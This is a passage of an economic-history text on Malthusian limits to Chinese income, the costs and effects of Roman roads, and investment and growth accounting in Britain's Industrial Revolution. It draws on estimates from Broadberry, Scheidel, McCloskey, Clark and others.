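Income in China did not decline steadily. Broadberry and colleagues estimate income per head at $853 in 980, $1,032 in 1400, $865 in 1600, $1,103 in 1700 and $599 in 1840, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. They put bare subsistence at about $400. They judge their margins of error to be 5 to 15% for the Song and under 5% for the Qing. Even if income in 980 was 15% lower than they estimate, it would still have been about a fifth higher than their figure for 1840.

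### Separating the two limits

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, provide a simple model of how population can absorb a gain. Output Y depends on the amount of land X, the number of workers L and the level of technique A, which includes irrigation:

Y = (A·X)^α · L^(1−α)

Output per worker is then (A·X/L)^α, which falls as more people share the same land. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is γ/ρ times income. Population is constant when each adult has one surviving child, which happens when income equals ρ/γ. This income does not depend on land or technique, so better irrigation cannot change the level to which income returns. Better irrigation raises the population that the land supports, in proportion to A.

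Suppose α is one half, which is reasonable for China because rent was typically around half the harvest. Suppose also that new waterworks double the productive power of the land. Output per worker rises by 41% at once, so the next generation is 41% larger. With more people on the land, the gain in income shrinks to 19% after one generation, 9% after two and 4% after three. Eventually the population doubles and income returns to where it started. Malthusian population growth can therefore cancel nearly all the income gain from a very productive investment in less than a century.

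Diminishing returns to canals are a separate limit on growth. Suppose that a second set of works costs as much as the first but raises the land's productive power by only a quarter, because the best sites and most of the water are already in use. Output per worker then rises by 12% at first, and population eventually grows by 25%. If population stayed constant, people would keep the 12%, but further canals would add less and less until income per head stopped growing. A full population response would also be enough to stop that growth by itself. Even if canals had constant returns, China would end up with more people at the same income.

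Chinese farm output grew about 0.24% a year for 860 years, so the returns to expanding and improving farmland had certainly not fallen to zero, whatever happened to income per head. But a rough calculation suggests that they were low. With exponents of one half on both land and labour, the growth in farmland and population alone would have multiplied output by 7.3, compared with the actual 7.7. That leaves about 5% for better seeds, manure and water control on existing fields, net of the loss from the poorer quality of newly ploughed land. This understates the contribution of irrigation, which also helped to create the new farmland, and an error of 20% in the Song land area would change the result by about 10%. Even so, the extra investment per *mu* does not seem to have raised output much beyond what more land and labour alone would have produced.

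The fall of the Ming dynasty is good evidence for Malthusian adjustment. War and disorder reduced the population in the seventeenth century, and income per head was about a quarter higher in 1700 than in 1600. By 1750, with the population growing fast again, income per head had fallen to $727. This resembles England after the Black Death. But the simple model does not explain why Chinese income then fell well below its level under the Song and Ming. That decline requires a fall in ρ/γ itself, for example because more children survived at a given income.

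### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

The historian Mark Elvin offered a different explanation in the early 1970s. China had large markets, skilled farmers and a good deal of scientific knowledge, so he did not think backwardness could explain its stagnation. He argued that Chinese farmers had become so good at using traditional methods that they could make no further gains with them.

His diagram has labour on the horizontal axis and output on the vertical axis. A straight line from the origin shows how much food a given number of workers needs to survive. A curve shows how much they can produce with one practice, meaning one combination of known tools, fertilisers and water control. It rises steeply at first, then flattens, because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less. The gap between the curve and the line is the surplus. The argument then goes as follows:

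1. Population grows until the curve meets the line. The whole harvest now goes to feeding the people who grow it.
2. Farmers find a better combination of known methods, such as more careful irrigation or heavier manuring. This shifts them to a higher curve and brings back a surplus.
3. Population grows again until the higher curve meets the line, and the process repeats.
4. Each curve lies closer to an outer curve, which is the most that traditional technique can produce. When farmers reach it and population catches up, more labour, capital or organisation adds nothing.

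This last meeting point is called the high-level equilibrium because the land supports as many people as it can with the existing technique. It is a trap because people have no surplus left to invest in new methods. If output is proportional to the square root of labour, half the harvest is surplus when the population is a quarter of its maximum, and there is no surplus when the population reaches its maximum.

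Elvin's argument combines both limits. Each curve flattens because of diminishing returns to labour on fixed land, while the outer curve reflects diminishing returns to every input under fixed technique. Population growth moves the economy along the curves. Elvin added that cheap labour made labour-saving machines unprofitable, and that Chinese water transport was so efficient that in the early twentieth century it could still carry most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes. Good old capital, such as these boats, can therefore lower the return on new capital that would eventually be better.

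### Criticisms of the trap

The most basic criticism is that the diagram assumes what it is supposed to explain. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, an essay on Elvin's theory, develops this point in detail. The outer curve is an upper limit only because technique does not change. A new crop or pump would raise it, and nothing in the diagram makes such an invention less likely at the last meeting point than at earlier ones. The diagram shows what happens if technique stagnates, but something else, such as the lack of a surplus, has to explain why it does.

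That explanation also has problems. The economic historian Kang Chao objected that population could reach Elvin's limit only if people shared food perfectly equally. Otherwise it would stop growing when an extra worker added just enough to feed himself. In the square-root example, half the harvest is still surplus at that point. Victor Lippit estimated that about 30% of rural output was potentially available for investment, mostly in the hands of landlords, moneylenders and officials. If he is right, China had the means to invest, and historians have to explain why the people who held the surplus did not invest it in better farming. The income estimates also suggest there was a surplus, since $1,103 in 1700 is far above subsistence.

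In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Europe's richest areas and the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, had similar living standards until about 1800. Both were short of land. In his view, north-western Europe escaped this shortage largely because it had coal nearby and could import the produce of land in the Americas. If so, a trap within Chinese farming cannot explain why the two regions diverged.

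Broadberry and colleagues accept that regional comparisons matter but find that the gap opened earlier. Assuming that the delta was always 75% richer than China as a whole, as it was in the 1820s, they estimate that Dutch income per head was 42% higher than the delta's by 1750. Pomeranz has since moved his date for the divergence to between 1700 and 1750. The earlier date weakens his original argument that coal and colonies explain the divergence, but it doesn't vindicate Elvin, because the delta could still have matched most of Europe until about 1700, when on Elvin's account the trap was already taking hold.

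Elvin's critics also dispute his account of population. James Lee and his collaborators argue that Chinese families deliberately limited births, so population did not simply grow until food ran out. The economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth itself led to better farming, because people adopt more laborious methods only when land becomes scarce. On her view, much of China's irrigation was a response to having more people to feed.

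*Factor endowments, vent for surplus and involutionary process in rural developing economies* (López Jerez, 2021) combines Boserup's idea with Elvin's. When land runs short, farmers leave it fallow for less time and spend more hours preparing, manuring and weeding it. Output per hectare rises, but output per hour of work usually falls, at least initially. Without a major change in technique, maintaining production takes more and more labour. This is a problem for Lewis's model of surplus labour, because if irrigated farming needs nearly everyone, factories cannot hire workers cheaply, and growth through investment in industry is harder to start.

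### A test across countries

China's history alone cannot show whether population growth generally absorbed gains in output. Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing population density and income per head across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the Malthusian account is right, countries with better land and technology should have had more people per square kilometre but similar incomes per head.

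Causation between technology and population density could run both ways, since a dense population may itself produce better technology, as Boserup argued. The study therefore used a source of technological differences that later population could not have affected: the number of years since most people in a country's present territory took up farming. Societies that began farming early could support rulers, scribes and craftsmen sooner, and in the data they had more advanced communications and transport thousands of years later.

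Something else might have caused both early farming and dense population. To address this, they also used the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region in prehistory. These species made early farming more likely, but should have had no other effect on population in 1500, because crops and livestock had spread widely by then. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of the difference in farming dates that the wild species account for.

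Ashraf and Galor compared 147 countries in 1500, allowing for latitude, access to water and continent. A 1% longer history of farming went with 1.09% more people per square kilometre, and 1% more productive land with 0.58% more. With the wild species as instruments, the effect of farming history rose to about 2.1% in the 96 countries that had the data. In the 31 countries with income figures, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher density but only 0.16% higher income, and the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same countries, 1% more productive land went with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar. Countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 also had faster growth in density over the next thousand years, but not in income.

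This evidence strongly supports the idea that most of the gains went into population growth. It does not show whether canals had diminishing returns, because the land measure uses modern data on soil, climate and arable area, and the technology measure does not separate waterworks from other technology.

The income result is also less certain than the density result. With so few countries, the true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.4%, rather than the estimated 0.16%. At the upper end, a country with twice as long a history of farming would have been about a third richer. The sample was too small to use the wild species as instruments for income.

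The income data are a more serious weakness. They come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose early figures Broadberry and colleagues describe as "controlled conjectures". Maddison put Chinese income at $600 in 1500 and assumed that it stayed there until the nineteenth century, while Broadberry and colleagues estimate $858 for 1500. If a historian fills gaps by assuming that poor societies had similar incomes, a regression on those data will find that technology made little difference to income. Ashraf and Galor recognised this danger and reported that their results survived checks for it, but no check can replace missing records. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has more recently criticised the population data that such studies use, arguing that for many countries nobody knows how many people lived there so long ago.

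Better-documented countries also show that population growth did not always absorb all the gains in output. In the estimates that Broadberry and his co-authors collected, income per head rose from $876 in 1348 to $2,440 in 1750 in Holland, and from $777 to $1,710 in Britain. Clark disputes the British series, and Holland was a small trading economy that could import much of its grain. But if these figures are even roughly right, income per head could rise for centuries before the Industrial Revolution when technique and trade improved too fast for population growth to cancel the gains.

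## Roman roads

More food can lead to a larger population instead of more food per person, as it did in China. Roads might do more to raise living standards, since cheap transport lets each region specialise in what it produces best. Rome is a good test because its roads linked a market that stretched from Britain to Egypt.

### What Rome built and who paid

*Itiner-e* (de Soto, Pažout and colleagues, 2025) maps 299,171 km of roads in the Roman Empire of about AD 150, 59% more than the previous map. Some of the increase comes from newly covered regions, and some from drawing mountain roads with their bends instead of as straight lines. About a third of the total is main roads, which are documented by milestones or ancient texts. The total includes older tracks that the Romans took over, and researchers know the exact location of only 2.7% of it. Nobody knows when most of the roads were built,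 so we cannot track how much Rome invested in them from one century to the next.

An older estimate puts the total length of the paved roads at about 80,000 km. The state built them mainly to move troops (Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues, 2021, *Roman Roads to Prosperity*). The first great one, the Via Appia, dates from 312 BC, when an army fighting near Capua was short of supplies from Rome. Magistrates called censors, and later the emperors, commissioned the roads, legions usually built them, and officials in Rome managed them. Local governments looked after the smaller roads, and travellers sometimes paid tolls at bridges and city gates.

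Landowners also contributed. According to an inscription from AD 123, the emperor Hadrian rebuilt almost 16 Roman miles of the Via Appia (a Roman mile is about 1.5 km) with about 1.15 million sesterces of his own and 570,000 from the owners of nearby land. At this price, about 109,000 sesterces a mile, all 80,000 km of paved road would have cost about 6 billion sesterces. Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, put the empire's total income at close to 20 billion a year, so the paved network cost roughly 30% of one year's income. This estimate relies on a single repair in Italy, and new roads through mountains or marshes must have cost more. But even at three times the price, the network would have cost less than one year's income, spread over four centuries. The Appian Way is therefore a weaker example of heavy ancient investment than McCloskey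 suggests, and medieval peasants put aside far more of their income as seed.

### Freight charges in Diocletian's Price Edict

In AD 301 the emperor Diocletian tried to stop inflation by fixing maximum prices for hundreds of goods and services, including freight. The historian Walter Scheidel (2013), in *The shape of the Roman world*, used the edict to compare the cost of moving a kilogram of wheat one kilometre:

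| Transport | Denarii per kg of wheat per km | Cost relative to sea |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.00067 | 1 |
| River, downstream | 0.0034 | 5 |
| River, upstream | 0.0068 | 10 |
| Wagon | 0.035 | 52 |

For the sea figure he added up the charges for 55 routes and divided by their simulated length. Thayer Watkins's *Rome* cites an earlier calculation by Richard Duncan-Jones that carrying wheat 100 Roman miles cost 55% of its value by land and 1.3% by sea. Wheat that travelled 180 miles by wagon therefore cost about twice as much as at the farm, so cities far from water had to get most of their food from nearby.

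These were legal maximums, and sellers may have ignored them. Scheidel argues that only the ratios matter for his purpose. He finds them plausible because early eighteenth-century England had ratios of 1 to 5 to 23 for sea, river and road. In *Explaining the maritime freight charges in Diocletian's Price Edict* (2013), he compared 48 sea charges with simulated sailing times and found a correlation of 0.88, at about one denarius per day of sailing. The officials who wrote the edict evidently knew how long voyages took, though this does not prove that anyone paid these prices.

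The wagon ratio is more than twice the English one, even though many Roman roads were excellent. Scheidel attributes this to unusually cheap sea transport, because one state controlled the whole Mediterranean and had suppressed most piracy and tolls. If he is right, much of Rome's transport advantage came from peace at sea, to which roads contributed only indirectly, by moving soldiers.

### The share-times-saving calculation

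How much can better transport raise a country's income? Multiply the share of output spent on transport by the part of it that the improvement affects, and then by the proportion of the cost saved. McCloskey (2009), in *Domestic Reshufflings, Such as Transport and Coal*, applies this to British canals and railways. Transport never takes more than 10% of national income, in her estimate. Half of the traffic already went by natural waterways, which the improvements did not affect. On the other half, costs fell by 50%:

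0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

So national income gets a one-time rise of 2.5%. She calls this Harberger's Law, after the economist Arnold Harberger. The gain is small because it is a fraction of a fraction. Britain's actual transport share between 1780 and 1860 was nearer 6%, which would reduce the gain to 1.5%. Both gains are tiny beside the sixteen-fold rise in income that she wants to explain.

The basic calculation counts only existing traffic, but cheaper transport also creates new traffic. Suppose the affected traffic doubles when its cost halves. Each extra load was not worth sending at the old price, so its owner gains less than the full saving. Counting only the old traffic gives a gain of 2.5% of output, and counting all the traffic at the full saving gives 5%, so the true gain lies between the two.

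Returns diminish because each halving of the cost leaves less to remove. A second halving saves only 1.25% of output on the same traffic, half as much as the first. However many times the cost halves, the total saving cannot exceed the 5% of output that this traffic originally cost. The gain from unlimited software is limited for the same reason, as the section on partial automation explains.

Nobody knows what share of Roman output went on transport, but McCloskey's figures can serve as a generous guess. If roads had added 2.5% to income every year and cost 30% of one year's income, they would have paid for themselves in 12 years, before upkeep. The real return was probably lower, because army engineers often built roads straight over hills too steep for loaded ox carts. Still, the network could have been an excellent investment while raising income per head by no more than a few per cent,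 because the return is measured against the cost of the roads, which was small compared with the whole economy.

### Larger markets and specialisation

The calculation leaves out the effects of cheap transport on the rest of the economy. Larger markets allow workshops to grow and workers to specialise, so goods become cheaper to make as well as to move. Merchants also carry techniques from place to place.

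McCloskey answers that some of these "dynamic" effects are the original saving counted twice. A coal mine near a new canal becomes more valuable, for example, but only because its coal is cheaper to deliver. People do reinvest part of their extra income, but how much this adds depends on the size of the first gain. In the earlier Solow example, reinvestment eventually raises a 2.5% gain to 3.8%. She puts the measured benefits of firms clustering together at about 10%, and points out that expensive transport can also cause clustering, by forcing industry into the capital.

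Her best answer concerns theories in which larger markets raise productivity so much that growth becomes self-reinforcing. If that were enough, she argues, almost anything could have started the process at almost any time, "from Tyre and Rome to the present". This makes Rome an important case, because few economies before 1800 had such a large market. It does not prove that gains from scale are small, since they might begin only above some size of market or level of technology.

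The economic historian Peter Temin argues in *The Roman Market Economy* that trade, markets and the Roman peace were critical to the empire's prosperity. *Transport costs and economic change in Roman Britain* summarises his evidence from wheat prices. Wheat in each place sold for roughly its price in Rome minus the cost of shipping it there, as it would in a single market. But on his figures the price doubled with every thousand kilometres by sea, whereas freight at Duncan-Jones's rate would have added less than 10%. Either handling, spoilage and merchants' profits cost far more than freight, or the few surviving prices are misleading. If these other costs were that high, better roads and ships could have removed only a small part of the cost of trade.

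### Roman income per head

No Roman income statistics survive, so historians reconstruct them from wages, prices and comparisons with later societies. Scheidel and Friesen started from evidence that an unskilled worker earned about 3.7 kg of wheat a day. If 40% of people worked 225 to 250 days a year at that wage, total wages would come to 333–370 kg per head of the population. Adding the income of the rich and the state raises this to about 490–600 kg. They treat this as a minimum because it leaves out the higher earnings of craftsmen and merchants. In six later pre-industrial economies, labourers' families typically had about 64% of the national average income per head, and applying this ratio to Rome gives an average of 681 kg.

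They settled on about 680 kg of wheat, or $610–700 in 1990 international dollars. This is slightly below England and the Netherlands in 1500, and about half the Dutch level in 1600. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, used 750 kg and $900 for about AD 165. Most of the increase in dollars comes from a change in the conversion rate, since the amount of wheat rose by only 10%.

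Temin is more optimistic. His publisher describes ordinary Romans as probably better off than any other large group before the Industrial Revolution. The economist Mark Koyama writes in *Why Rome Declined and Modern Europe Grew* (2017) that Temin's estimates put Roman Italy level with the Dutch Republic in 1600 and the whole empire perhaps level with Europe in 1700. Koyama thinks this is plausible as an upper limit. The difference from other estimates is small for Italy, where Alfani and colleagues put income at 3.1 times subsistence, or about $1,240, compared with $1,381 for the Netherlands in 1600. But Italy paid no direct land tax and received taxes from the provinces, so other regions produced some of its income.

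In *Roman economic performance and inequality*, Scheidel (2022) revised his estimate of the empire's total income upwards by about a seventh. He allows that income per head could have been as high as in seventeenth-century France. Anyone who thinks it was higher, he argues, has to explain where the extra output came from, because Roman technology was no better. That is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend partly on comparisons with later societies. Scheidel and Friesen assumed from the start that Rome was poorer than the Netherlands in its Golden Age, so their estimate isn't independent evidence that it was.

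These figures describe the empire near its peak. They do not measure growth, but they do put an upper limit on it. If average income was $400 in 200 BC, the subsistence level and the lowest it could plausibly have been, and reached $900 by AD 165, it grew by an average of 0.22% a year, about the same as McCloskey's figure for England before 1800. A higher starting income would mean slower growth. Population was also growing, by one estimate from 46 million in AD 14 to 61 million in the 160s, so part of the gain in output went into feeding more people.

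The rise did not last. Lo Cascio and Malanima conclude in *Ancient and Pre-Modern Economies* that income per head around the Mediterranean rose and fell within a narrow range, with no long-run increase from antiquity to the eve of modern growth. Income per head in the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern part of Rome, was an estimated $680–770 in about AD 1000, close to Scheidel and Friesen's estimate for the second century. The historian Aldo Schiavone, whose work Koyama discusses, blames slavery. In his account, trade expanded by using more slaves, which weakened the incentive to build machines and gave manual work a low status among the people who could have improved it. Whether or not slavery was the main cause, growth stopped while the roads were still there, so they were not enough to sustain it.

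### Roman roads and present-day prosperity

Dalgaard and colleagues asked whether places with more Roman roads are richer today. They divided the empire of AD 117 into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude and kept those with at least one major road. For each of 693 squares, they measured the share of land within 5 km of such a road and compared it with modern roads, population and the brightness of night lights, a common stand-in for economic activity. They compared squares within the same country and language area, and allowed for climate, terrain and distance to the coast.

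Map squares with more Roman roads had more large settlements in AD 500, and today they have more roads, more people and brighter lights at night. The link with modern roads is modest. Once geography is taken into account, 1% more Roman road goes with about 0.11% more modern road.

Good land could explain the link between Roman roads and present-day prosperity if it attracted both Roman builders and modern cities. To test this, the study compared Europe with North Africa and the Middle East, which gave up wheeled transport between the fourth and sixth centuries. Camels had become the better choice there, and in Diocletian's edict an ox cart cost about 20% more than a camel for the same load. Camels did not need paved roads, so the old highways fell into ruin, while Europeans kept using their carts and roads. If geography explained the link, Roman roads should predict prosperity in both regions,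 but if the roads themselves mattered, they should predict it only in Europe.

In AD 500, places with more Roman roads had more settlements in both Europe and the region of North Africa and the Middle East, and the link was if anything stronger in the latter. Today, Roman roads predict modern roads and economic activity in Europe, but not reliably in North Africa and the Middle East. The study suggests that market towns could have helped the effect survive the fall of Rome. Along the old Roman frontier in Germany, medieval market towns were more likely to appear on the side with the dense Roman network.

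This is good evidence that more than geography was involved, but the absence of a clear link in one region does not prove that the effect there is zero, and the two regions differ in much more than their carts. The maps could also create a false link between ancient and modern roads, because historians often work out the course of a lost Roman road from a later road on the same route. When Dalgaard and colleagues used only the roads that their atlas marks as certain, most results held, though the link with settlements in AD 500 was no longer statistically significant.

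They also say that their method cannot tell whether roads made people more productive or only drew activity away from other places. If the roads mostly moved activity, towns on them gained at the expense of towns without them, and Europe as a whole gained little. Even a real gain would be a level effect. If the roads had made Europe permanently 2.5% richer, they would have added about 0.001% a year to growth over two thousand years. Europe had already had them for more than 1,500 years when its modern growth began.

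## Saving and investment in Britain's Industrial Revolution

In Britain, unlike in Rome or imperial China, income per head kept growing. It rose from $1,250 in 1700 to $1,706 in 1820 and $3,190 in 1870, in 1990 international dollars, according to figures that McCloskey (2009) considers conservative in *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories*. If Lewis and Rostow were right, the share of income that Britain invested should have risen sharply as this growth began.

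### The investment share, decade by decade

The economic historian Charles Feinstein published the first systematic estimates of British investment in 1978. In 1985, Nicholas Crafts kept Feinstein's investment figures but divided them by his own GDP series. That series grew more slowly, so GDP was larger in the early decades and investment was a smaller share of it. Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021), in *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, then recalculated the share with new figures for both investment and GDP.

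| Decade | Broadberry and de Pleijt | Crafts | Feinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 3.3% | 4.0% | 8% |
| 1770s | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9% |
| 1780s | 4.8% | 7.0% | 12% |
| 1790s | 7.0% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 1800s | 6.3% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 1810s | 5.7% | 11.2% | 11% |
| 1820s | 4.9% | 11.7% | 12% |
| 1830s | 7.5% | – | 12% |
| 1840s | 10.5% | – | 12% |
| 1850s | 9.7% | – | 10% |
| 1860s | 10.2% | – | – |

Crafts and Feinstein use 1850s prices throughout, while Broadberry and de Pleijt use each decade's own prices, which explains some of the gap between their estimates.

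Rostow expected investment's share of national income to double to 10% or more in the two decades after 1783. In Feinstein's figures it was already 12% in the 1780s and then barely moved. In Crafts's figures it rose slowly over sixty years. In the newest figures, by Broadberry and de Pleijt, it jumped in the 1790s, fell back, and reached 10% only in the 1840s. Lewis's account fits these figures better, because it has the share rising from 4 or 5% to 12 or 15% without tying the rise to two decades. Crafts's figures show a rise from 4% to almost 12%, and Broadberry and de Pleijt's reach nearly 14% in the 1860s when overseas investment is included.

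These series cannot show whether investment or growth came first. Few records of industrial investment survive, so Broadberry and de Pleijt followed Feinstein in assuming that firms spent on buildings and machines in proportion to the increase in industrial output. That is a sensible guess, but it means the industrial investment figures are calculated from output.

Comparison with the rest of Europe counts against saving as the trigger of the Industrial Revolution. McCloskey puts British thrift in the period somewhat below the European average. The Dutch are the hardest case for Lewis and Rostow to explain. In the eighteenth century they had enough savings to lend heavily to foreign governments, including Britain's, and could borrow more cheaply than the British, but they industrialised decades later. Crafts thought Britain unusual in paying for its early industrial investment at home, since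 other countries at a similar income received a good deal of foreign capital. Brezis (1995) objects that the debate over Rostow looks only at domestic saving, although foreign lending can also finance investment and would have made British growth less dependent on British saving.

### Cheap mills and borrowed money

Early factories needed little fixed capital, meaning buildings and machines that last for years. A thousand-spindle cotton mill of the kind Richard Arkwright pioneered in the 1770s cost around £3,000, and a spinning jenny for a cottage cost a few pounds. Firms needed far more money for working capital, the raw materials and unsold goods they held. On Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures, the stocks held in industry and trade were worth five times as much as all of industry's buildings, machines and mines in 1750, and still two and a half times as much in 1800.

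Short-term credit could cover much of the cost of a mill's stocks. A mill owner bought raw cotton with a bill of exchange, a written promise to pay in a few months, and tried to sell the yarn before the bill fell due. Because his suppliers were financing his stocks, he could put his own savings, and whatever he borrowed from family and friends, into the mill. Some owners also paid for buildings and machines with short-term loans, which worked only as long as lenders agreed to renew them.

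McCloskey, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, argues that an expansion of credit can supply savings when investors want them. Credit could let a man without a fortune open a mill, but the country as a whole still had to save. While bricklayers were building the mill, they were not growing food or making shoes. Unless they would otherwise have been idle, or foreigners made up the difference, somebody had to consume less, for instance because the new credit drove up prices.

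Still, all the cotton mills and their machinery were worth only £46 million in 1860, less than 2% of the national capital stock, according to Clark's *Too Much Revolution* (2000). Most of the rest was houses, other buildings and public works. Yet Clark estimates that spinning and weaving produced about 40% of the country's productivity growth between 1760 and 1860. McCloskey would dispute that percentage because it relies on the assumption that productivity did not grow in most of the economy. She points to studies that found progress in glass, chemicals, shoemaking and other trades. If she is right, total productivity growth was higher and textiles contributed a smaller share of it.

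### Working through the growth accounts

Growth accounting gives each input a weight equal to its share of national income and counts the growth that remains as TFP growth. If owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%, and markets are competitive, then 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4% and 1% more labour by about 0.6%:

growth of Y = 0.4 × growth of K + 0.6 × growth of L + growth of TFP

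Broadberry and de Pleijt use these weights and measure capital as fixed capital other than houses. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, British output grew by 2.28% a year, capital by about 2.9% and labour by about 1.2%. Capital therefore contributed 1.15 percentage points and labour 0.70, which leaves 0.43 for TFP. Growth in capital and labour accounts for about four fifths of the growth in output.

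To explain output per head, subtract the growth of labour from both output and capital:

| Growth per year | Output per head | Due to capital deepening | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690s to 1830s | 0.34% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 1830s to 1860s | 1.11% | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Capital deepening explains less than a quarter of growth in the long first period, which includes the famous inventions, and about 60% in the railway age. When Broadberry and de Pleijt add houses and working capital, its share after the 1830s falls to a half. McCloskey wrote in 1981 that "ingenuity rather than abstention governed the industrial revolution." Broadberry and de Pleijt reply that thrift and a growing workforce governed it as well. This is true of total output, but their figures for output per head support McCloskey's view until the 1830s.

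Clark's account for 1760 to 1861 also includes land, with weights of 35% for capital, 50% for labour and 15% for land. Output per head grew by 0.5% a year. Capital per head grew by 0.35% a year, which contributed 0.12 points. Land per head shrank by 1.2% a year, which subtracted 0.18 points. TFP must have grown by about 0.55% a year, slightly more than output per head, because better technique also had to offset the fall in land per head.

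Much of the extra investment went into equipping a growing workforce. In the Solow example with a capital exponent of one third, the near-tripling of the investment share in Crafts's figures would eventually raise capital per worker fivefold. Clark puts the actual rise between 1760 and 1860 at 34%, and on Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures fixed capital per head little more than doubled between the 1690s and the 1860s. The rise was smaller partly because an economy takes decades to reach its steady state, and partly because the workforce was growing quickly. On Clark's figures, capital grew by 1.7% a year between 1801 and 1831, of which 1.4 percentage points were needed just to give new workers as much capital as existing ones had.

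### When English productivity began to grow

Growth accounts need figures for output and capital, which are poor before 1700. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, instead inferred English productivity since 1250 from wages and population. With land fixed, more workers mean a lower wage, unless productivity rises. The simplest version of their model is

wage = constant × A / L^0.7

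The exponent 0.7 comes from comparing the changes in wages and population across the Black Death, between the 1340s and the 1360s. It implies that halving the workforce raises the wage by 62%. If wages change by more or less than the change in the workforce implies, the difference counts as a change in productivity, A.

Between 1300 and 1450, population halved and wages rose steeply. Population then recovered and wages fell, until in the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity must have been about the same at both dates. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages predicts.

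Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, in a full model that includes capital and lets population respond to income, that productivity growth was zero until 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The start date is uncertain. Their simpler model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640, and the full versions make 1600 the most likely date. Broadberry and de Pleijt, using data on output and capital, also find almost no growth in total factor productivity between the 1450s and the 1640s and a good deal in the following half-century. In Clark's long series, however, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference to an error in his 2010 data.

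Slow improvements in technique raised productivity from around 1600, a century or more before the rise in investment that Lewis and Rostow thought had started growth. By Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures, fixed investment, which excludes seed, was 1 to 2% of GDP in the Middle Ages and 2 to 4% in the early modern period, and rose steeply only from the mid-eighteenth century.

But productivity in this method also includes the effects of foreign trade, colonial exploitation, better institutions and any lengthening of the working year that the model leaves out. The estimates after 1760 also depend heavily on how the model treats land. Bouscasse and colleagues let the exponent on land change over time, and it falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. If they hold it constant, productivity growth in the nineteenth century comes out at 16% a decade instead of 5%. They attribute the decline in the exponent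 to coal, because steam engines need very little land, unlike horses and firewood. England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal.

### Investment that better technique brings about

Growth accounting can overstate the role of capital, because better techniques make new capital more profitable and so attract investment. In the Solow model, a rise in productivity (A) increases capital per worker even if the saving rate doesn't change. Growth accounting attributes part of the resulting growth to capital deepening, although none of it would have happened without the new techniques. Clark allows that technical advance may drive capital accumulation.

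A common correction counts only increases in the ratio of capital to output. Output per worker is y = A·k^0.4, and capital per worker k equals the capital–output ratio times y. Substituting and solving for y gives

y = A^(1/0.6) × (K/Y)^(0.4/0.6)

Capital that merely keeps pace with output leaves K/Y unchanged, so its effect now counts towards technique. Applied to Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures, the formula gives:

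| Growth per year | Output per head | Due to a higher capital–output ratio | Due to technique and the investment it induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690s to 1830s | 0.34% | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| 1830s to 1860s | 1.11% | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Capital's contribution falls from 60% to 35% in the later period and below zero in the earlier one, when capital grew more slowly than output.

Saving still mattered, because an economy that grows faster has to invest a larger share of its output to keep the ratio of capital to output (K/Y) constant. British output growth roughly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.28% a year. If 2% of capital wears out each year, the investment share would have had to rise by almost two fifths to keep K/Y constant. Better technique created the demand for that capital, but people had to save more to supply it.

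### Technique built into machines

It is just as easy to give investment too little credit. Much new technique reaches workers only through investment, since a spinner cannot use a better machine without buying one. Solow himself made this point in 1960. If a new machine costs as much as the old one and spins twice as much yarn, a statistician who values machines at cost sees no change in capital and records the gain as TFP, even though a country that had stopped investing would not have had the gain.

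The British figures may contain this error. Broadberry and de Pleijt adjust the value of buildings and machines for inflation using price indices that combine wages with the cost of materials. A steam engine that took the same labour and iron as an earlier one therefore counts as the same amount of capital, even if its design was much better. A similar problem arises with the decline in the importance of land that Bouscasse and colleagues measure. The decline appears in their results as a change in the production function, but it required investment in mines, engines, canals and railways.

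The gain from investing in better machines depends on how much it lowers the average age of the stock. Suppose each year's new machines are 2% better than the last year's. If faster investment cuts the average age from 20 years to 15, the average machine becomes 10% better, and with a capital exponent of 0.4 output rises by about 4%. The stock cannot keep getting younger, so this raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how quickly designs improve. In Britain the gain was probably limited, since railways, mines and industrial machinery made up only about a fifth of the capital stock even in 1860.

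### Higgs and Allen on what investment did

In the Independent Institute's reply to McCloskey, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that investment in one form of capital makes it more worthwhile to invest in the others. He draws on his own work on American growth between 1865 and 1914, which distinguished material capital, human capital and intellectual capital, his term for the technical and organisational knowledge that firms use. Secure property rights, a growing population and cheaper transport strengthened the incentive to invest in all three. He thinks no single factor was enough, not even the respect for merchants and innovators that McCloskey puts first.

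Higgs is surely right that these investments supported one another. A mill was worth building only where mechanics could keep it running. But he includes technical knowledge among the investments, which concedes much of what McCloskey claims. Knowledge differs from other capital because every mill in the country can use the same design at once, while a second loom serves only one more weaver. If knowledge counts as capital, it becomes hard to distinguish the claim that accumulation caused growth from the claim that new technique did. Higgs also does not explain why the process took hold in Britain when it did.

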